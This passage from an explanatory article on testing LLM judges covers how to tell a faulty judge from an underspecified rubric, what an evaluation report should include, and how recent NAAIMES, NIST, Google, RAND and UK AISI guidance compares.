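One judge in the same study, GPT-5.4 Mini, does seem to be faulty. It gave the three answers 7.5 to 8, close to examiner C's scores. But its justifications described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, and it still placed the answers in the tier for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. The regulation clearly makes reasoning part of the grade, so the judge apparently broke a stated rule even though its scores were close to an expert's.

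An evaluator can tell the two problems apart with a few disputed texts:

1. Run the identical prompt again several times. If the verdict keeps changing, the dispute may be noise.
2. Ask the judge a separate factual question, such as "Does this answer cite section 1023/1?" A wrong reply means that the judge has misread the text.
3. Ask two or three people who know the standard for independent verdicts, and have each one mark the sentence in the rubric that settles the matter. If they reach the same verdict from the same sentence and the judge doesn't, the judge is at fault. If they disagree, or can't find such a sentence, the criterion is unfinished.
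4. Take an unfinished criterion to whoever is responsible for the standard, and write the decision into the rubric.
5. Test the judge under every prompt variant on new texts that raise the same issue. If it breaks the new rule, it is faulty as well.

For the Thai exam, the fourth step might produce the rule "An answer that omits a decisive section scores at most 1" or "Omitting a decisive section lowers the reasoning by one tier". A score of 7 for the first answer would be a clear error under the first rule but might be correct under the second. Until someone chooses between the rules, nobody can determine which score is right, even with more human labels or a better model.

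Sometimes people agree on a verdict but can't find a sentence in the rubric that supports it. They probably share an assumption that the rubric leaves out, and a judge may not apply it, so it should be added to the rubric. In other cases, people read the rubric differently, and either nobody has the authority to choose between the readings or both are legitimate. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest testing judges against each human reading instead of a single average. The evaluator can then write a version of the rubric for each reading and report both results.

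### What a report should contain

The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see which results depend on the prompt, because a reader can't assess the judge from an accuracy figure alone.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Judge prompt | The full text, including any system prompt, the rubric, the scale, examples and the order of the criteria |
| Judge model | The exact version, provider, dates and settings |
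| Prompt variants | Every variant tried, with the reason for dropping any of them |
| Repeat baseline | Agreement between identical runs, next to agreement across variants |
| Human labels | How the evaluator chose the texts, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed |
| Errors on each criterion | The share of bad texts passed and of good texts failed, with the counts |
| Main conclusion | The result under every variant and under every unresolved reading of a criterion |

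The evaluator should fix the list of variants, and check that they call for the same judgment, before seeing how they affect the main result. Otherwise the evaluator could easily drop a variant that gives an unwelcome result. A conclusion that holds under every variant is also more convincing if the variants differ substantially.

Requiring the same conclusion under every prompt variant can be too strict when the difference between two systems is small, because chance alone may reverse the conclusion once in ten or twenty variants. The evaluator can check this by repeating the evaluation with the same prompt and counting how often the conclusion reverses. If it reverses about as often as it does across variants, the reversals are due to too little data rather than the wording.

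Here is a sample results paragraph with invented numbers:

> The judge (model version, settings and full prompt in the appendix) marked 500 answers from each of two systems under five wordings of the rubric, twice per wording. Its verdicts matched on 96% of answers when the wording was repeated and on 90% when it changed. System B passed more answers than System A under all five wordings, by 5 to 12 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero under four of them. Two nurses independently labelled 200 answers, and a third settled their 14 disagreements. Under the main wording, the judge passed 4 of the 45 answers with a wrong dose (9%) and failed 5 of the 155 with a correct one (3%). It passed 12 of the 57 unclear answers (21%) and failed 9 of the 143 clear ones (6%). The results do not establish which system is clearer, because B led on clarity under three wordings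 and A under two.

The last sentence matters, though it is easy to leave out because the result is inconclusive. Someone who had tested only the main wording might have reported a lead in clarity as a fact about the systems.

### How current guidance compares

NAAIMES guidance published in July 2026 covers much of this list. It tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs and to record the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring settings. It also recommends running repeated trials and reporting uncertainty.

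NAAIMES says that evaluators may consider several judges or rubrics, but its main omission is a check on whether rewording a rubric without changing its meaning would change the conclusion. It does require the same rubric and grader for every system. A fair comparison needs this, but the same wording can still favour one system's style, as prompt 2 does in the invented example when one system writes longer answers.

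The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on the same subject in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST accepted comments until the end of March. NAAIMES builds on this draft and refers readers to it for more detail.

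Google's advice deals more directly with judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends scoring the same output several times, measuring agreement with experts by a chance-corrected statistic, and using more than one judge. The chance-corrected statistic guards against a lenient judge that looks accurate because most of the test items are valid. But none of the three steps would reliably detect a conditional criterion. In JudgeSense, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical coherence ratings when the same prompt was repeated, but not when the prompt was reworded. In the invented example, kappa was the same for both prompts. The bar-exam judges agreed with one another on an issue that the regulation had left open.

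Google also recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, to limit the halo effect. But RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that a single rubric reduced the error in scores by 9 to 25 percentage points, while splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The two recommendations have partly different aims, since separate scores can influence each other less without being closer to human scores.

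In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute propose studying the judge and the tested systems together, using Bayesian generalised linear models. This family of statistical models includes forms of logistic regression. The same analysis can assess the judge's reliability and answer the evaluation's main question, as UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains.

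An evaluator could include the wording of the judge prompt in such a model:

score = average + system + wording + (system × wording)

The third term measures how much the wording shifts all scores uniformly, and the last measures how much it changes the difference between the systems. If the last term is close to zero, with a narrow interval, the comparison holds across the tested wordings even if every score moves. If it is large, the evaluator should report the difference separately for each wording.
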